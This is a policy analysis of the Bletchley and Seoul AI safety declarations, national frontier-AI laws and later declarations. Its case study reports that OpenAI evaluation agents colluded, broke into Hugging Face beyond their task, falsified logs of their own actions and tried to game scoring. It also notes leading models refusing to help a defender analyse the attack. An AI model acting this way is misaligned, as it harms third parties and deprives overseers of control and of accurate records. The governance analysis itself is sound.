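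Open-weight models are "publicly available", so the ministers' frameworks would cover them. But governments did not say when a developer may release weights or what it should test first. The Hugging Face case supports both sides of the argument over releasing weights. Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* reported that Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, because leading American models had declined to help. Those models could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, treated this as a sign of how much the two countries' AI industries depend on each other. On the other hand, OpenAI could switch off its prototype after the break-in, which would have been impossible if its weights had been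 public.

The passage that comes closest to covering liability is paragraph 1.1 of the Ministerial Statement, where ministers encourage developers and others to "remedy adverse impacts". They don't specify who owes what to whom, or which country's courts would decide disputes.

Legal responsibility for an AI agent's attack is hard to settle even within one country. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that American prosecutors who use the main federal hacking law must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone at the company telling them to. A former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit said he would not consider a charge under the current law. One attorney disagreed in part, arguing that after several such incidents a company can no longer claim it did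 not know what its agents might do. Other experts preferred civil lawsuits, consumer protection rules or new laws.

A foreign victim would face these problems as well as a question of jurisdiction. Such cases have already been reported. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that thousands of OpenAI agents had allegedly taken control of a German website in May. Johnson also links to a September Reuters report about OpenAI models that had accessed Australian government systems.

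### What happened at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal evaluation of how good its models were at cyberattacks. According to OpenAI (2026), the evaluation used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks and had left off the filters it uses in its products.

The agents were supposed to work separately in a closed environment. An error in the test made some of their tasks impossible, and the agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Some recognised that the attack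 was outside their assigned task but joined anyway.

Agents also studied how to alter the records of their own actions. METR found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it on a small scale.

KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI hadn't noticed until after the FBI was notified, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Both accounts could be true if OpenAI found the activity by itself, but only after the FBI was notified.

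The explanation of the agents' goal also changed. In July, OpenAI thought they had been trying to get the test's answers. A month later, METR concluded that they seemed mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. The change shows why a government might want more than the developer's first account, though it isn't evidence of bad faith, since OpenAI had called its findings preliminary.

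### What did the texts require of governments?

The incident closely resembles the evasion of human oversight that ministers had warned about in paragraph 1.4 of the Ministerial Statement. The United States, where both companies are based, had agreed to all four texts. The table shows the passages closest to each step the country might have taken.

| Step | Closest passage | Did it create a duty? |
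|---|---|---|
| Warn other governments | Statement of Intent, 2.4: "monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" | No. Monitoring is one of several optional steps, and leaders did not mention warnings |
| Investigate | Ministerial Statement, 1.2: promoting external evaluations | No. An evaluation tests a model, whereas an investigation examines what went wrong |
| Share findings | Statement of Intent, 2.4: sharing information about models and their risks "as appropriate" | No. This step is also optional |
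| Halt the model | Bletchley Declaration: "as appropriate act"; Ministerial Statement, 1.4: the "necessity of preventing" misalignment | No. Governments did not specify any action |

The scope problem in paragraph 1.2 also arises here. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial model, though OpenAI was running it without its normal safeguards. The prototype was never going to be available to anyone. A government reading the paragraph strictly could have accepted responsibility for one model but not the other, although both took part in the same attack.

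The companies issued the first public warnings. Hugging Face also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI named several outside firms it was working with, but its public statement doesn't mention notifying a government.

Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), responded quickly, publishing an advisory on 24 July that described the incident and recommended limits on what AI agents can do. Publishing such advisories is ordinary work for a cyber agency, and this one cites Five Eyes guidance but none of the summit texts. It was useful to Australian businesses, but the incident had already been public for days, so it didn't give other governments early notice.

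**Investigation.** Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI asking for a briefing and noting that it had apparently failed to detect the attack in real time. The letter could not compel OpenAI to answer.

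A coalition of US state attorneys general demanded transparency, asserting that OpenAI posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm to their states", as the Iowa Attorney General put it. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena. The subpoena rests on Alabama's own state powers, so it did not depend on the summit texts, to which Alabama is not a party.

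The European Commission has the clearest legal basis of the governments involved, but its AI Office could not enforce the AI Act's rules on these models until 2 August, after the break-in, and the responsible unit had 36 people, according to The Next Web. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had entered three outside organisations during tests, first handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

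By early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. But the AI Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt about models that escape a testing environment.

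METR produced the most detailed independent account, at OpenAI's invitation. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at the company and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents in training and its planned fixes, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR later called for fuller investigations, which according to The Decoder would examine whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. No government had promised at Bletchley or Seoul to arrange such an investigation.

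**Sharing findings.** The public information available to other governments came mostly from OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR, though American officials may have told their allies more in private. Public sharing was declining. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that the American safety institute had been told to stop publishing its evaluations. If the reports were right, the order was still consistent with the Statement of Intent.

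In the week that OpenAI came forward, the British institute announced that a model it was examining had tried to hack its testing systems, and that every frontier model it had tested had attempted to cheat. It didn't name the developer of the model that tried to hack its systems. An outside government would therefore have learned that cheating was widespread, but not which company to ask about the hacking attempt.

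OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. There is no public sign that a government ordered this. When asked the following week about controls on AI companies, Trump said, "I don't want to restrict them from doing great work here", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He’s Looking at AI Controls*.

The US government did have some power to act, however. In June it had blocked the release of two Anthropic models on national security grounds, and it restored access several weeks later. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) mentions a letter imposing export controls. That power comes from American law, not from the summits. It works best on models that a company wants to offer to customers, and it is doubtful that it could have stopped a test inside OpenAI's own systems. Trump's June executive order on AI was no substitute.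 The national cyber director told a conference that its drafters had tried to keep it from being regulatory (CyberScoop, 2026).

Two members of Congress responded with a bill. Representative Lieu's office said the bill would create federally accredited auditors and a new post to oversee AI security.

### An unreleased model that can help with a biological weapon

Suppose a government that agreed to all four texts learns of a different danger. A developer in its territory has an unreleased model that can substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody has misused it so far.

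The Ministerial Statement addresses this case more directly than it does the Hugging Face break-in. The ministers' warning about such weapons, in paragraph 1.3, isn't limited to released models. But on what to do about them, the ministers said only that assessing the risk "may involve" defining and measuring the capability, which the government in this example has already done.

The other passages add little. The government accepted a role in promoting external evaluations, which could give it a second opinion. It planned to help identify a threshold for severe risk, but governments never agreed on one. Its framework for managing risk has to cover the model only if "available" includes a product still in development. The declarations do not oblige the government to tell the other parties, to make the developer improve its security, or to prevent the release.

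A country that agreed only to the Bletchley Declaration, such as China or Brazil, would have even less guidance. In that declaration, governments said they were "especially concerned" about biotechnology, but resolved only to act "as appropriate".

The duty under the Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540 to prevent others from making these weapons is more demanding, and it applies whether or not anyone has released a model. A government that knew about this model and let its developer leave the weights poorly protected would find it hard to argue that it had taken this duty seriously. The case against the government is weaker if the developer has strong security and nobody is known to be planning an attack, since a model that gives advice is not itself a weapon. Neither instrument clearly obliges the government to warn other states about the model.

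The lack of a duty to warn is more serious in the biological case than it was in July. Because the July intrusion was on Hugging Face's own servers, the company found it without help and could tell the public. In the biological case, perhaps only the developer and one government know. If someone stole the model, other countries might learn of the danger only after an attack.

There is also a good reason for secrecy, since criminals might learn from a detailed warning which model to steal or what to ask it. But a government could warn a few trusted counterparts that a dangerous capability exists without explaining how the model provides it.

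### Was it too early to settle these matters?

Defenders of the declarations can argue that a first political text should establish a shared concern and leave the details for later. Twenty-eight countries, including rivals, had a few months to agree on the Bletchley Declaration, and a clause on military AI might have driven several away. Few officials in 2023 could have predicted how an agent would escape from a test, so a detailed rule might have covered the wrong thing.

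This is a good defence for most of the gaps. American lawyers can't agree on who is liable when an agent from one American company attacks another, so a summit could not realistically have settled liability between countries. Open weights involve a trade-off, as Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model showed. An agreement on military use would need negotiators from defence ministries and very different terms.

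The defence is less convincing for internal models, because governments did more than leave them for later. The Bletchley Declaration had no "available" limit, and governments added one at Seoul, perhaps to protect research or keep classified projects out. EU legislators had far more time and space and also left it unclear how far their rules apply to research, so the problem is hard. But ministers could have exempted research in general and still covered models powerful enough to cause severe harm from inside a company.

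The declarations do not require governments to tell each other about serious AI incidents. Governments could have named a contact in each capital and promised to call the others after one without predicting the July break-in, defining frontier AI precisely or agreeing on liability. They could have qualified the promise to protect secrets. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months. They acted only after a disaster, which partly excuses the officials at Bletchley, but by Seoul leaders had already considered monitoring AI incidents and chose to list it as something they "may" do.

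## With no enforcement, what has made governments act?

Domestic politics has done more than the declarations to make governments act, and since July 2026 so have incidents in which AI agents broke into real systems. The EU, California and South Korea have binding rules in force for frontier developers, and most of these rules would probably exist without the summits. The UK, which hosted the first summit, has no statute on frontier AI. The summits' clearest influence is indirect. Companies promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and legislators in the EU and the United States then wrote such frameworks into law.

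### What enforcement would consist of

Enforcing an agreement requires monitoring, regular reports, a way to find out whether a member has broken it, and a consequence if one has. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which ministers mentioned at Seoul, has all four. Its members send yearly declarations about certain chemicals and plants to a permanent organisation in The Hague, whose inspectors visit the plants. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of another. If a state breaks the rules, the others can restrict its rights, as they did in suspending Syria's vote in 2021, or take the case to the UN Security Council.

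No organisation monitors the Bletchley and Seoul commitments or inspects what governments have done. Governments mentioned reporting only once, without saying to whom they would report. They also agreed on no consequence for a breach, not even a discussion at the next summit.

The lack of a treaty only partly explains the lack of enforcement. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, also sets its standards against money laundering without a treaty, but its members review one another's rules and publish a list of countries that fall short. Banks then treat those countries with more caution. Governments at Bletchley or Seoul could have agreed to something similar without making their promises legally binding.

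### What can move a government anyway?

A scheduled summit can prompt governments to act, because ministers like to arrive with something to announce. The UK and the United States both announced their safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. But a summit date is less effective when the work is difficult and nobody in particular is responsible for it. Governments missed their deadline for proposals on risk thresholds despite knowing the date of the French summit.

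Reputation works in a similar way. A government that wants to be known for AI safety has a reason to fund a good testing institute, which is visible and meets little opposition. It has less reason to pass a law that developers dislike. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a British government that presented itself as a leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

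Parliaments can put more pressure on governments, because ministers have to answer them. On 4 September 2026, eight weeks after the attack on Hugging Face began, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what incidents companies had to report and whether their voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and noted that no single body coordinates AI regulation.

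On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on companies to assess their own risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He announced plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, and was considering additions to a cybersecurity bill, for instance on how organisations would report near misses. The next day another Commons committee began an inquiry with evidence from people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Within a week the government had proposed an amendment to the bill.

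The declarations seem to have had little to do with the change. In the statement, Narayan cited the growing autonomy of AI agents as a reason to act and mentioned neither Bletchley nor Seoul. Onwurah's letter was about the promises companies made, not the government's. The sequence of events doesn't prove that Parliament caused the change either, since ministers were reacting to the same incidents as the committees.

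Courts can sometimes use a political promise to decide what a legal duty requires of a government. In the *Urgenda* case of 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court required the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The duty came from the European Convention on Human Rights, but the judges relied on targets that countries had repeatedly endorsed at climate meetings to decide how large the cut had to be. A similar case on frontier AI would be much harder to win, because governments have endorsed no comparable numerical target. No court appears to have ordered a government to act on the basis of the Bletchley or Seoul texts.

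### What national laws require

A national law can provide what the declarations lack, including a regulator, compulsory reports and fines. The table covers the five main laws and measures that apply to frontier developers. None cites Bletchley or Seoul as its basis, so the last column is a judgement based on their timing and content.

| Law | Main duties | Penalty | Status in December 2026 | Would it have come anyway? |
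|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models with systemic risk, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 | Perhaps, but probably with different duties |
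| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Perhaps; it largely follows California |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Assess and reduce the risks of very large models, monitor safety incidents | Up to 30 million won, about $20,000, after a grace period of at least a year | In force since 22 January 2026 | Probably |
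| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | Assess the security of services that could influence public opinion and register their algorithms; control content | Warnings, orders to suspend a service, and penalties under other laws | In force since 15 August 2023 | Yes |

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, two and a half years before Bletchley. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later, partly because of ChatGPT, and agreed on them in December 2023. Member states gave final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened. So the Seoul texts can't have led to the Act, and Bletchley came too late to have had much effect.

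The summits could more plausibly have influenced the Code of Practice, which experts wrote between autumn 2024 and July 2025 to explain how developers can comply with the Act. The Act requires the EU's AI Office to take international approaches into account when it encourages such codes, but doesn't specify which approaches. Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, but the legal duties behind it apply either way. Those that sign must give the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria for risk management, as Stelling and colleagues explain.

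This is much stricter than Seoul, where each company decided what its framework would contain. By June 2026, Mistral AI, for example, had not published the framework it promised at Seoul. But it has signed the Code, so if it offers a model with systemic risk, it must give the AI Office a framework, and the Office could question it if it doesn't. Meta refused to sign the Code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to comply with the Act.

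The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, a power that none of the four state texts provides. It has had little time to use its powers, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

In SB 53, California's legislators describe publishing safety frameworks as an existing industry practice that not all developers follow well enough. The law requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models used only internally. Including internal models closes part of the gap ministers left at Seoul by limiting their own frameworks to "commercially or publicly available" models.

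Seoul's influence is easiest to trace in California. The promise at Seoul probably helped make safety frameworks common, and California could then require something that most leading developers already had. Without the summit, legislators might still have passed a law on frontier AI, since an earlier and stricter Californian bill was already under discussion in February 2024, but perhaps they would not have built it around frameworks.

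California's law also carries over a weakness from the company frameworks. A developer breaks the law if it violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company could reduce its legal risk by making its framework vaguer. The fines are also small. The law's main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

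The duty to report incidents is more valuable, since governments made no such promise to each other. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack would count. The law covers loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, which fits the case better, but it makes exceptions for tests designed to bring out that behaviour.

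South Korea passed its AI law in December 2024, seven months after co-hosting the Seoul summit, but members of its parliament had been proposing AI bills since 2020. The summit more likely influenced the part of the law that gives a legal basis to the country's AI safety institute, which opened in November 2024. A large foreign developer could easily afford the fines, though it also has to consider its relations with the ministry that enforces the law.

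**China** already regulated generative AI when its vice-minister spoke at Bletchley. Its measures protect the state's control of information as well as users' safety, and they don't apply to models that aren't offered to the Chinese public. China addresses the severe risks named in the Bletchley Declaration, such as loss of control, mainly in a voluntary governance framework that a national standards committee published in September 2024. The framework came after Bletchley, but this is weak evidence that the declaration played a part, because China had its own reasons to write it.

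### The White House Accord

The United States has no federal statute of this kind. Instead, in September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

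In some ways the Accord is firmer than the Seoul texts. Its deadlines are only weeks away, and anyone can ask each company in January for the name of its auditor. But the companies are due to hire auditors a month before the standards exist, so it isn't clear what the auditors will check against at first. The companies also face no set penalty for missing a deadline.

Companies have other reasons to comply. Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models, and companies that remember this will be reluctant to embarrass the White House. The Accord therefore has some force, but how much depends on what the administration wants at the time. A later president could drop the Accord as easily as Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI.

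The Accord is also a national measure, and the summits seem to have had little influence on it. The companies made their promises to their own government, and Trump has rejected international control of AI.

### Does the UK have a law on frontier AI?

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the UK's lack of rules for AI developers to a policy from before the Bletchley summit. Under that policy, existing regulators would govern how people use AI but not the technology itself. ChatGPT made officials doubt whether this was enough. They responded by setting up a safety institute and holding the summit, but still did not introduce rules for developers.

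In its 2024 election manifesto, the UK Labour Party proposed "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning, it made a similar promise in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation. No such bill had followed by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The government had obtained powers to make some AI safety rules under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them.

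The nearest thing to a frontier AI law is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that the British government proposed on 19 October. In an UnHerd opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) writes that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions if they refused. The law could cover a developer if an energy company or data centre relied on its model. Smith objects that Parliament had very little time to examine such broad powers.

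These powers would be considerable, but they concern the security of essential services. A model that a developer in California uses only for its own research would probably fall outside them. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that detailed rules would come after a consultation with industry. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as "progressing through Parliament".

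On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concluded that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The committee praised the AI Security Institute but stressed that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that it will hear about incidents, or that a company will act if its own safety assessment is more favourable than the institute's.

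The committee listed ten gaps. The table pairs each one with the closest passage in the texts the UK agreed to in 2023 and 2024, and with the laws from the previous table.

| Gap in the UK | Closest passage in the summit texts | Does one of the five laws address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | A plan to develop proposals on thresholds | Partly. Companies that sign the EU Code define their own levels of risk |
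| Statutory powers to get access to models | None. Access was voluntary in the testing plan from Bletchley | Yes, in the EU |
| Independent verification of safety claims | A role in promoting external evaluations | Partly. The EU Code requires outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Safety "across the AI lifecycle", without specific controls | Partly. Californian frameworks must cover internal use |
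| Safety evidence before release | Developers' "strong responsibility" to test | Partly. The EU Code requires a report on each model around its release |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Monitoring of incidents, as an option | Yes, in the EU and California |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | "As appropriate act" | Yes, in the EU |
| Safeguards for irreversible release, such as open weights | None | No specific rule |
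| Liability and redress | Encouraging developers to "remedy adverse impacts" | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None | Yes, in California |

On several of these points, the UK had agreed to a general aim at a summit but three years later had no legal power to pursue it. Other legislators have at least partly addressed eight of the ten gaps, so most are within what a law can do. The other two, liability and open weights, are also among the hardest questions the declarations left open.

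The committee thought no single law would be enough and recommended combining targeted rules with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also argued that a government accountable to Parliament should decide which risks society should accept, a decision the government now mostly leaves to companies.

### The government's answer

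Governments normally have two months to reply to a Commons committee report, so a formal reply is due in January 2027. But the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law on 6 December. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it passed such a law (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). He also opposed legally requiring independent tests before release. He said that it was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026).

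Reynolds has a serious point about leverage. Most frontier developers are American, the UK is a smaller market than the EU, and the White House has once interrupted the British institute's access to new models. Officials fear that a new regulator could cause the institute to lose this access again, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. If so, giving a regulator the power to demand tests might end the testing the UK already gets.

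However, a single country can pass such a law, as South Korea has done with a smaller economy than the UK's. South Korea hasn't visibly lost access to leading models as a result, though the law's fines are too low to have put much pressure on developers. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

The best available figures on access are inconclusive. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith treats this as evidence that regulation reduces access. But the UK had no frontier AI law, and the EU has other demanding rules, such as those on data protection. The AI Act itself therefore probably accounts for only part of the four-percentage-point difference between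 the UK and the EU.

Reynolds's position is also hard to reconcile with the government's own amendment, which would let ministers require tests from some developers. The two can be consistent, because a power that ministers may use against a supplier of essential services is much narrower than a general duty to test before release. But by seeking that power, the government has accepted that British law can reach foreign developers.

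### Is the voluntary form a strength or an excuse?

One of the two main claims that defenders of voluntary declarations make is that declarations are quick. The UK took about five months to get from announcing the Bletchley summit to an agreed text, while the EU took more than five years to get from a proposed law to powers it could use against developers of general-purpose models. But legislation can also move quickly. California's governor signed SB 53 less than nine months after its sponsor introduced the bill, about as long as governments had to produce the threshold proposals they never delivered.

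The second claim is that only a voluntary text could have brought in both China and the United States. Ritchie and colleagues describe the Bletchley Declaration as the first major international declaration on AI safety that both countries supported. This was an achievement, and a demand for inspections would very probably have prevented it. But the joint support didn't last. China agreed to none of the Seoul texts, and within two years of Bletchley a new American administration had turned against international control of AI. Governments gave up nothing by joining, which made it easy to sign and later lose interest.

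Critics reply that voluntary texts let governments appear to act, and the UK is the best evidence for this. It hosted the summit and agreed to every text, yet its business secretary now argues against the kind of law his own party promised. A minister under pressure can cite the summit and the institute as proof that the government takes the danger seriously. But this doesn't prove that Bletchley took the place of a law. The UK had decided on light regulation before the summit, and without the summit it might have had neither a law nor an institute.

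The critics' case is weaker for the company promises. These were also voluntary, and eight of the twenty companies did not keep them, but enough companies published frameworks for legislators to see what one looked like and require it from large developers. The promises helped bring about a law because they required companies to produce a document that others could read, criticise and copy, which most of the governments' own promises did not.

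The voluntary form was a good choice for a first text in November 2023, when the alternative was probably no joint text. But that doesn't justify the lack of any review. Governments could have asked each party to publish, before every summit, a page or two on what it had done about frontier AI. China or the United States might have refused, but there is no public sign that anyone proposed it to them.

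## Do the later declarations close the gaps?

Two declarations that governments published in autumn 2026 close some of the gaps on paper. They cover cases missing from the Bletchley and Seoul texts, such as models that a company uses only internally, harm that crosses borders, and warnings after an incident. But they set no deadlines and appoint nobody to check on progress, and neither the United States nor China is a party to either. The two AI summits since Seoul, in Paris and New Delhi, attracted far more governments but produced very little on frontier risks.

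The table compares the four main successor texts. The two from autumn 2026 stayed open to new signatories, so the counts carry dates.

| Text | Parties | Frontier risks named | Specific duties | Deadline | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 58 countries on 11 February 2025, including China but not the US or UK | None of the severe risks from Bletchley; risks to reliable information | An observatory on AI's energy use | None | None |
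| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries by late February 2026, including the US and China | Security and trustworthiness in general terms | Voluntary initiatives, mostly on access and skills | None | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission on 21 September 2026; 21 countries a day later | Systems that get around safety tests and break into real systems | Three demands, but no firm promises by the signatories | None | None, though leaders want UN members to explore a body that could verify |
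| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 6 states and 10 companies on 9 November 2026; 9 states and 9 companies on a list of 10 November | Cyber and weapons misuse, growing autonomy, misalignment, loss of control | Common evaluation framework, shared repository, shutdown mechanisms, whistleblower channels | None | None |

### How far did safety recede in 2025?

France replaced "Safety" with "Action" in the title of its summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds by then, but the main announcements in Paris were about funding. President Macron presented €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €200 billion fund for Europe.

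*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, described discussions of risk at the summit as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Organisations gave presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and the new International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. The opening speaker told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. RUSI found that discussion of present-day harms was muted too.

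Reports differ on how many parties agreed to the summit's final text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) gave 58 countries on the day. ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025) gave 60 countries and organisations, and Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* gave 62 signatories. Part of the difference probably comes from bodies such as the EU and the African Union Commission, which agreed to the text but are not countries.

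In the statement, the parties mention Bletchley mostly as a past event. In passages that AI for Less Suffering reproduces, they "commend" the earlier summit and welcome an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. Reporters Without Borders was pleased that the parties mentioned threats to reliable information, which governments had not done at Seoul, but it found no concrete measures against those threats.

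The United States and the UK both refused to join the Paris agreement, for nearly opposite reasons. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reported that the British government found too little "practical clarity" on global governance and nothing on national security. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could hold the industry back.

A lack of clarity can't have been the UK's whole objection, because the UK had written and promoted the Bletchley Declaration, which is hardly clearer about who should do what. The complaint about security is more convincing, since the government put "Security" into the name of its AI institute that same month. The government may also have wanted to stay close to the new American administration, though it did not give that as a reason.

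The shift away from safety was much greater in the leaders' statement at Paris than in the work of companies, scientists and safety institutes. Around the time of the summit, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, scientists had completed the first full safety report, and the institutes were testing models together. The shift also began before Paris, when the hosts at Seoul added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda.

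India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Governments there concentrated on spreading the benefits of AI, for example through wider access to computing power, training for workers and uses in science. Their declaration has more parties than any of the other texts. They include the United States, which had refused to join the previous year's declaration. Joining was probably easier this time because the declaration consists of voluntary initiatives, which placed no obligations on a government that opposed regulation.

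### Why did it return in 2026?

A month after New Delhi, Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs, suggested in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that rapid progress on global rules might become politically possible only in a crisis, when the harm from doing nothing would be too great to ignore.

The attack on Hugging Face in July was much smaller than the kind of event that argument was about, since nobody died and the company contained it. But it gave leaders a real incident to cite. In the Call for Control, published ten weeks later, they wrote that AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", behaviour that governments at Bletchley could only describe as a possibility.

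Warnings from inside the industry were the other, perhaps more immediate, reason. Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, publicly warned about the speed of development. A week later, in mid-September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), which carried the interview, reported that Støre was in close contact with colleagues abroad.

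Støre and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched the Call for Control on 21 September. Their joint announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), cites recent warnings by scientists and by the heads of the largest American AI companies about where those companies were heading. It also notes that the UN secretary-general ranks uncontrolled AI alongside the climate and inequality crises as an existential risk.

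The timing supports both explanations. Leaders did not act together in the weeks after the July attack, but they did within days of the warnings, and the annual UN gathering gave them an occasion. The Bletchley Declaration is a much less likely cause. Leaders did not mention it in the Call for Control, and half of the countries that first signed the Call, including Norway and Finland themselves, had not agreed to any of the Bletchley or Seoul texts in their own names.

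### What does the Call for Control ask for?

The text is less than a page long. Its three demands, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), address different groups:

1. **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
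2. **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate common standards and become more transparent, including through shared reporting of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. **UN member states** should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

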